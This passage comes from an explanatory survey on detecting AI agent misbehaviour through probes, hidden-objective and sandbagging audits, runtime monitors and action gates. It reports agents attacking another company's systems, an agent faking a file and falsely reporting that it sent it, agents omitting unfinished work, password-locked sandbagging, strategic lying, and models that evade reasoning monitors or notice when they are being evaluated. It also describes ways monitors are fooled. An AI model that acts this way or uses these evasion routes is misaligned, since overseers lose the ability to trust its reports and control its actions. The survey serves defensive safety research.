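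An accurate telecom probe would show that the activations contain information about the contract, but not that the model uses that information. The probe might also have learned something that merely accompanies ended contracts, such as longer conversations.

### Changing the activations

To test whether the model uses the information, the engineers could push the activations in the direction w, towards "contract ended", and let the model continue. If the resume call disappears, but remains after an equally large push in a random direction, then w probably influences the decision. They would also have to check that the model still does other things normally, since any large enough disturbance can stop a particular call.

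*Legible Failures* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a similar mistake, in which models mix up who has which obligation in a text. A probe read the pairing from the activations. Where the probe disagreed with the model's answer, the method pushed the activations towards the probe's reading, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose on all eight models. *Legible Failures* also counts the wrong answers each intervention repaired and the right answers it preserved, and compares the method with several controls. Apparently, the models often represented the correct pairing but did not use it. If the same thing happened at step 28, repeating the contract date in the prompt might not help much.

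Interventions can also show that a label is misleading. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many "features", which people or language models then name from the texts that activate them. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), intervening on features labelled as deception did not prevent clear cases of strategic lying. The name of a feature is therefore weak evidence of what it does, since either the labels were wrong or the lying arose from computation spread over many features.

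### Written reasoning

Written reasoning can be more specific than any probe. In the incident OpenAI reported in July 2026, agents under test attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lu and Bengio quote one agent's reasoning from the lead-up to the attack. The agent acknowledged that such an attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

However, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a rationale can help a model reach an answer without faithfully describing how it did so. If the telecom agent writes "The customer has paid, so I can restore the line," the date may have played no part in its decision, or it may have influenced the decision without being mentioned. Reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore stronger evidence than reasoning that looks innocent.

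*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) accepts that, for the models of the time, an explicit statement of intent to deceive is sound grounds for labelling an example deceptive. But if researchers take all their examples of deception from such statements, they can't tell whether a detector recognises deception or only the words that describe it.

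### What an alarm means

Suppose a probe detects 99% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones, and that one action in 10,000 is bad. Among a million actions, 100 are bad and the probe catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 good actions. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$

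or about one in a hundred. The alarm has still made a bad action almost a hundred times as likely as before, which may justify a closer look. It can't justify a conclusion about the agent. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

If a second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 98 genuine alarms and 100 false ones would still remain. Two probes on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the actual result would be worse.

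Kramár and colleagues address this problem by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they choose a threshold. They also pass cases to a language model when the probe is uncertain. Sending it about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. With n independent checks, each with false alarm rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a 5% rate per check, which leads to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks.

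### Probes on working agents

Two studies from October 2026 test probes on agents that use tools. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated shopping, email and music apps, under pressures such as a conflicting order from a superior or a damaged file. In one run, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own file under the original name, emailed that file and told the user it had sent the label. A language model compared each agent's reports with the log and marked those that misled the user.

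Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false claims on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a false claim. The AUROC was 0.979. At a threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 19% of the runs with false claims. It caught 57% at the 2% setting and all of them at 5%. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so if errors on separate turns were independent, the 5% setting would raise a false alarm in more than half of honest runs. Where false claims are rare, an alarm would be far less likely to be genuine than in this test, because about one run in nine here contained a false claim.

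The activations in this test came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. The result therefore shows that a second model's activations can help assess a record of behaviour. It does not show what happened inside Gemini.

Gao read the activations of the acting model itself, a small one called Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent received a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, a probe had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether it would carry out the instruction. Each test case consisted of ten attempts. A probe that averaged the activations reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. A high AUROC requires only that unsafe attempts usually score above safe ones, whereas a strict threshold has to lie above almost all the safe attempts,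 and a few of those scored very high.

Another of Gao's probes, which read only the last token, was set to give 10% false alarms but raised them in 18.7% of the test cases on new data. The test also had slightly fewer unsafe cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

| Probe | Target | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | False claims in an agent's reports | 19% of runs | Set for 1% of neutral turns |
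| Gao, averaged activations | Obeying a planted instruction | 0 of 38 cases | None (set for at most 5% of cases) |
| Gao, last token | Obeying a planted instruction | 20 of 38 cases | 18.7% of cases (set for at most 10%) |
| Kramár and colleagues, linear | Cyberattack requests in very long prompts | 1% | 0.5% |
| Kramár and colleagues, redesigned | Cyberattack requests in very long prompts | 97% | 1.2% |

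The two rows for Kramár and colleagues concern harmful requests from users, which are easier to detect than deception by a model. They show how much a probe's design can matter. The linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those in very long prompts, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens diluted the signal from a short harmful passage. The redesigned probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed only 3%, although its training data contained no long prompts.

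### Looking for a hidden objective

A probe needs a target, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues published the first prominent game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and three of the four teams found the hidden behaviour (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). That game had only one target model, and the same people cannot repeat it once they know the answer.

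*AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead of human auditors and 56 target models instead of one. The models were made by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. One model flatters its users, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the model's behaviour.

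The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings for the target to complete, and raised this to 58% without using activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

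One tool pushed activations in an "honesty" direction, and the success rate fell to 22%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed false leads. Sparse autoencoders sometimes gave a useful lead. In one set of models that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without sparse autoencoders, 8 of 16 with them, and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

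Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both sound models and models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on a test. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models.

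The blue team's deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, which made them more useful than reading transcripts. However, they also raised false alarms on sound models that the red team had given harmless quirks, and the blue team found the results hard to trust. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Finding a problem before it shows

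The main argument for internal evidence is that a safe model and an unsafe one may behave alike until the unsafe one does something harmful. Smith and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable model with a hidden aim would be very hard to distinguish from an honest one by its behaviour. If its activations represent that aim, a reliable detector could raise an alarm before any harmful action. In the sandbagging game, a probe detected a model that was imitating a weaker model's answers, which offers some support for this argument.

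Gao's analysis limits the argument. Activations are computed from the input, so an ideal observer with the same input and a copy of the model could work out everything they contain. But real observers are not ideal, and probes can help them. In a test on recognising high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text-based detector raised the share it caught from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting.

To train or test a deception probe, researchers have to label which examples are deceptive, usually based on what the model said or did. Smith and colleagues give several reasons to doubt such labels. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model told to play a secret service agent who lies to the President may be writing fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one such prompt with stage directions. A prompt can also seem to change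 what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was so hard to persuade otherwise that its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

Planting a behaviour in a model gives researchers a known answer, but the behaviour may still be a reflex. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) partly address the scarcity of good labels. With one to ten positive examples, adding all the available negative ones raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with balanced training. They tested this on spam detection and honesty under pressure. A developer could therefore start from a few carefully investigated incidents, but somebody would still have to establish that they were deceptive.

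The objection has less force when a probe targets a fact. The labels for a probe meant to detect an ended contract come from the database, so nobody has to decide what the model intended. However, such a probe does not reveal the model's motive.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe for deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which types they are worried about and choose probes to match. This is sensible for known threats, but it doesn't cover unknown ones.

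Open-ended audits search more widely, but their coverage is uncertain too. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily researchers can detect a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method used to plant it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success at detecting planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues respond by varying the training methods, which exposes tools that work on only one kind of model. However, nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model with a real hidden aim.

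Coverage can also shrink over time. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against a fixed probe can stop triggering it while the unwanted behaviour remains. Anyone who relies on a probe therefore needs to know whether the developer used it in training.

Findings about one step may not extend to a long run, because some deception is visible only across steps. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, an agent added songs to a playlist, abandoned the removals that the user had also asked for, marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Each statement was true, so a detector has to connect the request, the abandoned work and the final report to recognise the omission. Their probe test contained only two misleading runs without an outright false claim, so it provides almost no evidence about such cases.

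The redesigned Gemini probe solves part of this problem by finding a short harmful passage in a very long text, but an omission leaves no such passage to find. Setting the threshold on whole runs, as Gao does, addresses false alarms because the stated rate then accounts for the repeated checks.

### Claims this layer can support

Most internal evidence is descriptive on its own. A feature that activates on texts about AI regulation, or reasoning that mentions peers, gives an investigator something to follow up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families that a safety case can draw on.

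Probes and interventions can also support counts over a test suite if the researchers fix the method before the test. For example, "The probe caught 21 of 37 runs with false claims at the 2% setting" describes how well the probe detects false claims, but not how often the agent makes them. For an intervention, researchers can count the trials in which the output changed, but the count applies only to the model and prompts they tested.

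Exact claims about behaviour are out of reach, because nobody can derive from a large network's activations what it will do in every case.

A risk bound is possible in principle. Gao calculates that engineers need at least 59 independent safe cases, drawn from the same population as the deployment, to certify with 95% confidence that a probe's false alarm rate is at most 5%. Safe cases are plentiful, but by the same arithmetic, a 5% bound on the rate of missed bad cases requires 59 confirmed bad cases, all of them caught. If one action in 10,000 is bad, engineers would have to check about 590,000 actions to find that many, and they would need a way to recognise bad actions without relying on the probe.

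## Monitoring what an agent does

A monitor, unlike a probe, can establish that the telecom agent broke the contract rule, because the trace contains the evidence.

### From raw activity to a verdict

The monitor first translates the agent's raw activity into events. For the contract rule, it needs only two kinds: $e(\ell)$, when a lookup returns a past end date for line $\ell$, and $Exec(resume(\ell))$, when the framework restores that line. It discards everything else, including irrelevant fields in the lookup's record and any other calls and messages that come between these events.

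*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* defines the rest of the monitor as a state, a function that updates the state after each event, and a function that derives a verdict from the state. Here the state can be a set E of lines with ended contracts, which starts empty. An event $e(\ell)$ adds ℓ to the set. If a restoration arrives for a line that is already in the set, the verdict becomes "violated". On the run that Huang describes, this works as follows:

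| Step | Activity | Event | E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Lookup of line L1002 returns "Suspended", end date 31 January 2025 | $e(L1002)$ | {L1002} | Not yet decided |
| 14–27 | Customer pays the overdue bill | None | {L1002} | Not yet decided |
| 28 | Framework restores L1002 | $Exec(resume(L1002))$ | {L1002} | Violated |
| 37 | Agent transfers the customer to a colleague | None | {L1002} | Violated |

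The verdict stays at "violated" because no later event can undo the breach. If the agent had transferred the customer without restoring the line, the verdict would have become "satisfied" only at the end of the run, because the agent could still have restored the line until then.

Some monitors only check whether the agent has broken the rule yet. When such a monitor reports no violation, the rule may be satisfied or not yet decided, so showing the result as a green light on a dashboard overstates it.

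A monitor checking the rule "After every repair, eventually run a diagnostic" can't report a violation before the run ends, because the diagnostic might still come. Adding a deadline to the rule lets the monitor report a violation during the run. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a countdown. A trigger starts the countdown, and the required event cancels it. If the countdown runs out first, the rule has been broken.

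The translation into events needs more care when rules have deadlines. If a rule requires approval within the last six events, a monitor that discards routine lookups will accept older approvals than one that counts them. The opposite error occurs when a single tool call produces several facts and the monitor processes them as successive events, which makes every deadline run out too early without producing an error message.

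### During the run and afterwards

The same monitor can process events as they happen or read a finished log. A live monitor has only the history so far, but its verdict can arrive in time for somebody to act. Checking afterwards cannot prevent anything in that run, but it can use the whole trace and sometimes information that nobody had during the conversation. Four of Huang's twenty telecom rules depend on the benchmark's record of which fault it had planted in the phone. One of them requires the agent to check app permissions when these are relevant to the fault, and a live monitor could not determine whether they were.

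A finished log also helps engineers diagnose failures. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose recording each message, tool call, memory access and delegation as a typed step, with its source and the verdicts on it. Engineers could then find the first step that broke a rule and replay the run from the record. The paper gives definitions and metrics but no experimental results.

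Monitoring with explicit rules is rarely too slow to run live. In one test with three monitors, described below, checking an event took about five microseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to produce its next step.

### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on attacks that other researchers had recorded, taken from AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. STAC consists of 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless on its own, but the chain ends in a harmful step.

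The rules are in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that they can refer to any line, payee or file through a variable, as the telecom rule does, and "metric" means that they can set time windows. There are five rules, and each requires an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. With G for "always" and O for "previously", the first is:

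$G\ \forall a\ (destructive(a) \Rightarrow O\ approved(a))$

The five rules together flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o, and 71.8% of the STAC chains. They also flagged 29.3% of the 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, so a live monitor could have warned in time.

The study does not report precision (the share of alarms that are genuine), which depends on how common attacks are. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack and the rest were ordinary, about one alarm in 42 would be genuine at these rates. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

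Temporal logic made no difference to the AgentDojo figures. The recordings contain no approvals, so every risky action broke a rule, and checking tool names against a list of risky ones would have produced the same verdicts. In banking, where legitimate tasks also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs.

To find out what history adds, the study used these action-only checks as a baseline for two narrower rules. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of a malicious email. The final call looks the same in both. The narrower rule separates them by requiring that the payee has already appeared in the account data:

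$G\ \forall p\ (transfer(p) \Rightarrow O\ known(p))$

A similar rule for office tasks requires that the recipient of an email has appeared in a directory or calendar entry.

| Task | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office | Any unapproved export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
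| Office | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The figures for ordinary runs come from only 25 banking and 46 office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo's archive, the narrower rules removed the false alarm in 75 of 700 banking runs and 37 of 1,376 office runs. This supports using history, but the study did not compare its monitors with other guardrails. AgentDojo's own defences act while the agent is running, so replayed recordings can't provide a fair comparison.

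### What the trace has to contain

The payee rule depends on reliable evidence for $known(p)$. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run that presented the attacker's account or address as an ordinary directory entry. The rule then no longer flagged 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs. When they changed the rule to accept a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had made itself, none of the planted lines worked. Both versions had the same detection and false alarm rates on the original recordings, so an evaluation without this attack would not have exposed the weaker one. An attacker who compromises the lookup tool could still defeat both.

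A more basic cause of the missing approvals is that an AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. STAC has longer conversations, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. By contrast, in τ-bench, the forerunner of the telecom benchmark, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Approval rules could be useful there, but τ-bench has no attacks to detect.

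None of the attack collections has timestamps either. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to show that a rule could accept an export 12 hours after consent and reject the same export after 48 hours. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, an approval identifier and the state before and after the event. These results support their conclusion that temporal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

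Even a complete trace can be translated incorrectly. An early version of the monitor counted any tool with "ack" (short for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval. The name of the tool for inviting a user to Slack contains those letters, so each invitation suppressed every later alarm in its run. Fixing this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

### Place, order and wording

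On R-Judge, a third collection, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the harm in R-Judge is in what the agent writes, such as unsafe advice, and a rule about the order of tool calls cannot detect it.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) responds to such limits by dividing the work between three monitors. Its main example is an agent that plans medical evacuations for a military staff. The agent obtains permission for an aircraft to carry the protective medical marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft. The cargo field still reads "cargo", and only the free text mentions ammunition. Each call is allowed on its own, but together they break a rule by sending ammunition across the line under a medical marking.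 To detect this, a temporal monitor tracks the marking, a spatial monitor determines when the aircraft crosses the line, and a textual monitor checks the cargo description.

The spatial monitor also covers where data can travel, and this is the main argument against using a single language. Suppose a casualty record must never be able to reach a partner's computer through any chain of open channels. A first-order temporal formula can describe a chain of any fixed number of channels, but no single formula covers chains of every length in networks of every size. Engineers who know the network's maximum size can write out every possible chain, so the limit matters most when the network grows. The argument applies only to this family of logics, so a richer language might still handle everything.

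The textual monitor's judgement may be a guess, so the system has four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. It takes the most severe of the three monitors' results. An operator can decide whether the system should refuse an action after a presumed violation or only ask a human.

In a simulation with nine attacks, each monitor alone let seven succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together stopped eight, or all nine if a presumed violation was enough for refusal, and they refused nothing in nine harmless runs. They also missed no attacks in a further 400 generated runs that varied the same kinds of attack. These conditions were favourable because the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules. The textual monitor is a fixed list of keywords, which an attacker could avoid by paraphrasing. A later audit also found three tools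 that could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the spatial check, and the researchers fixed this before the final tests.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* presents AgenticRV, an interface for connecting several monitors to one run. It gives each monitor its own selection of the events and converts the different verdicts into a common form. Its example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. When the agent attempts a repair, a temporal monitor requires an approval within the last six events and a backup within the last three. A separate program inspects the destination and text of any report the agent sends out. Six of the 34 scripted tool calls were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they stopped all six without refusing a safe call.

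A monitor's result can depend on which events it receives and what details they include. In a second test, the temporal monitor had to check that each report's own incident had approval. When the researchers removed the incident numbers from the events, approval for one incident let the agent send a report about another. When they hid the part of the system where approvals happen, the monitor refused both legitimate reports. The phone company would face the same problem if it removed line numbers from its events to protect privacy, because one customer's expired contract could then block every line on the account.

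### Estimating the chance of a breach

The monitors so far report a breach when it happens or when the agent attempts it. ProbGuard, the system that Wang and colleagues describe, estimates whether one is coming. It reduces each moment to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. From past runs, ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another and estimates the probability of each transition:

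$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is the number of moves out of $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $s_i$. Adding 1 keeps a possible but unobserved move from getting a probability of zero. The resulting model is a Markov chain. A model checker (a program that calculates properties of such models) then computes the probability that a run from the current state will never reach an unsafe one. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes.

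In Huang's data, for example, a lookup returned an ended contract in 32 of the telecom runs, and the agent went on to restore the line in 30 of them. In a very simple model, the state "ended contract seen" has two possible successors: either the agent restores the line or the run ends without a restoration. The estimated chance of a breach is then (30 + 1)/(32 + 2), or about 91%. A monitor with this model would raise an alarm at step 10, which is 18 steps before the restoration.

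Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard learned its model from 30 past runs per task. With the threshold set at 90%, it intervened whenever the agent's estimated chance of staying safe fell below that level. It either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt and let the agent revise its plan.

| Response to predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
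|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |

Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, citing the fall from 40.63% to 14.07% as a 65.37% reduction. They also observe that monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, and they rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

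ProbGuard's warning times come from a driving simulator, in which the vehicle's software contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave no false alarms in the safe scenarios, and its average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation across seven scenarios. At 0.7, the longest average rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so 15.84 seconds is the useful figure.

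The probabilities are less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the household estimates are within 0.1 of the true values. The guarantee also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If the telecom model recorded payment but not the contract date, it would mix customers who are entitled to restoration with those who aren't, and its estimate would be wrong for both groups however many runs it learned from.

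Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes a monitor that updates its model of the agent's behaviour as the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action. For an agent that repairs software, choosing to run the tests is an action, and the tests may then pass, fail or time out. After each update, a model checker can calculate the highest achievable probability of a successful repair or the lowest expected number of further steps. An operator could use these figures to end a run that is repeating steps without progress. However, both figures are best cases, because they assume that the agent makes the most favourable choice each time. The maximum probability of a breach would be a worst case, which is more useful for safety. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements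 of its effect on safety.

### Forbidden acts and poor work

A rule can detect a forbidden act by matching a specific event, but poor work often produces no such event. In one of Huang's telecom runs, the agent worked for 49 steps without breaking any of the substantive rules or making a false claim, but it never fixed the customer's phone.

Monitors can catch some forms of poor work. Paduraru and colleagues suggest adding up unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and raising an alarm if the total does not fall over a set number of steps. This would identify an agent stuck in a loop, but not one that finishes each subtask badly.

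An agent might also put less effort into some tasks than others without saying so. For example, the telecom agent might fix 80% of faults for polite customers but only 70% of equally difficult faults for rude ones.

A monitor that checks one run at a time would struggle to detect that an agent leaves more faults unfixed for rude customers than for polite ones. The agent leaves some faults unfixed even for polite customers, so a single failure with a rude one is not unusual. Detecting the difference requires comparing groups of runs. Huang shows that no formula about a single trace can express a requirement that depends on this comparison, and places tests that compare runs outside the framework's logic.

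Written reasoning might reveal the reduced effort within one run, but it may be becoming less reliable as evidence. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

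### When a monitor reports nothing

If the trace is accurate and correctly translated into events, a reported violation proves that the agent broke the rule in that run, whatever its reasons. Over a set of runs, the monitor can count how often a rule applied and how often the agent broke it.

The absence of an alert is harder to interpret. The rule may never have applied. For example, the AgentDojo rule against switching off protections never fired because the benchmark has no tools for doing so. The trace may also lack the relevant event, or the monitor may have misclassified the event, as happened with the Slack invitations.

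A monitor that learns from examples can also miss violations because it was trained to detect something else. Huang trained one on whether the telecom runs had passed the benchmark. It detected 161 of the 231 runs that failed, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations, most of which the benchmark had rewarded. When Huang trained the same kind of monitor on breaches of the contract rule, it caught 22 of the 30 but also raised 42 false alarms. None of the methods Huang tried raised an alarm on 49 of the 456 runs, but Huang does not count those runs as compliant.

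A monitor's failure to report any violations is some evidence that the agent follows a rule, if the rule applied often and the monitor could observe every breach. The telecom policy allows only one tool call per message, a rule that applied in all 456 runs and that the agent never broke. Because the runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, Huang treats the tasks as the independent units. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.6% on the rate of violations for this rule alone, if future tasks resemble these.

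Even this inference fails if the agent behaves differently when observed. According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, GPT-6 Astra can detect when someone is evaluating or monitoring it, and it mentions this in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this made its tests less informative. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

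## Blocking actions before they take effect

A monitor reports the restoration at step 28 only after the line is back on. A gate runs the same kind of check before the framework carries out the call. When a gate blocks a call, the framework usually returns the reason to the model.

### What the guarantee depends on

A gate can rule out forbidden restorations only if every call that can restore a line goes through it. A gate on the resume tool is not enough if a tool for changing tariffs reactivates the line as a side effect, or if the agent can run commands that write directly to the database.

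The gate must also keep the history the rule refers to. Frameworks often shorten long conversations to fit the model's input limit, and a gate that reads the shortened version may miss the lookup that showed the contract had ended. When a customer hangs up and calls again, a new run starts with an empty history, so only the "deny unless in force" rule blocks a restoration until the next lookup.

Finally, the state that the gate checks must still hold when the call runs. Suppose the gate confirms that a contract is in force, but a colleague in a shop cancels it just before the resume call runs. The restoration is then wrong even though the check was correct. The company can prevent this by having the database perform the check and the change as one indivisible operation.

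Someone also has to decide what happens when the gate gets no answer, for example because the database is down. If the call goes ahead anyway, the guarantee no longer holds. The gate's code also has to be correct, which a formal proof can sometimes establish.

### Why refusing cannot make things happen

A gate can enforce the restoration rule because every breach happens at a particular call. If the gate blocks that call, the line stays off and the run still complies.

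A gate that works by refusing calls cannot enforce the rule "After every repair, eventually run a diagnostic." An agent breaks this rule only when it ends its run without a diagnostic after a repair, and by then there is no call left to refuse.

Engineers can partly work around this. A gate could refuse every other tool call until the agent has run the diagnostic, which turns the duty into a prohibition, but it could not keep the agent working or stop the customer from hanging up. Alternatively, the framework could run the diagnostic itself, but that goes beyond blocking actions, and it would fail if the diagnostic had to take place on the customer's phone.

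### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing gate rules. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and regularly receives money, but the user might later meet another Bob. The rule therefore allows transfers to family members and requires the user to confirm all others.

The ended-contract rule would look like this:

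```
rule @ended_contract
trigger resume_line
check
    contract_ended
enforce
    stop
end
```

When the model proposes a resume call, the trigger matches and the framework pauses. It then evaluates `contract_ended`, which is ordinary code that a programmer has to supply. If the result is true, the framework stops the agent. Otherwise, it runs the call. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can make the framework ask the user to confirm, have a language model re-examine the situation, or run another action, such as a diagnostic after each repair.

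Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code-running agents, simulated household robots and self-driving software. Its checks, which took milliseconds, stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous robot actions, and kept the vehicles within the law in every tested scenario.

Rules written by a language model did less well. About 96% of the actions flagged by the rules OpenAI's o1 wrote for the robots were risky, but the rules missed 29% of the risky actions. In driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

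### Agent-C: a solver at work while the model writes

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each call as the model generates it. For the telecom agent, it would work as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a resume call for line L1002.
2. Agent-C reads the facts that the rules mention from the database, such as whether the contract is in force. These lookups cannot change anything.
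3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, looks for some continuation of the run that satisfies every rule.
5. If one exists, the framework runs the call. If not, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model write something else.

With τ for the trace including the proposed call and Ψ for the rules, the call passes if

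$\tau \wedge \Psi$

has a solution. This test also shows how Agent-C treats duties. A missing diagnostic could still follow later, so the solver never rejects a call because of it. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds a marker for the end of the run and asks the solver again. If the diagnostic is still missing, the run ends with an error.

Agent-C can delete part of a call only with access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Companies do not fully reveal these probabilities for their commercial models, so for those models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again.

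Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. No agent broke a rule in any setting. They also counted the tasks that agents completed without breaking one:

| Model and domain | No gate | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.3% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
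| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | – | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | – | 43.5% |

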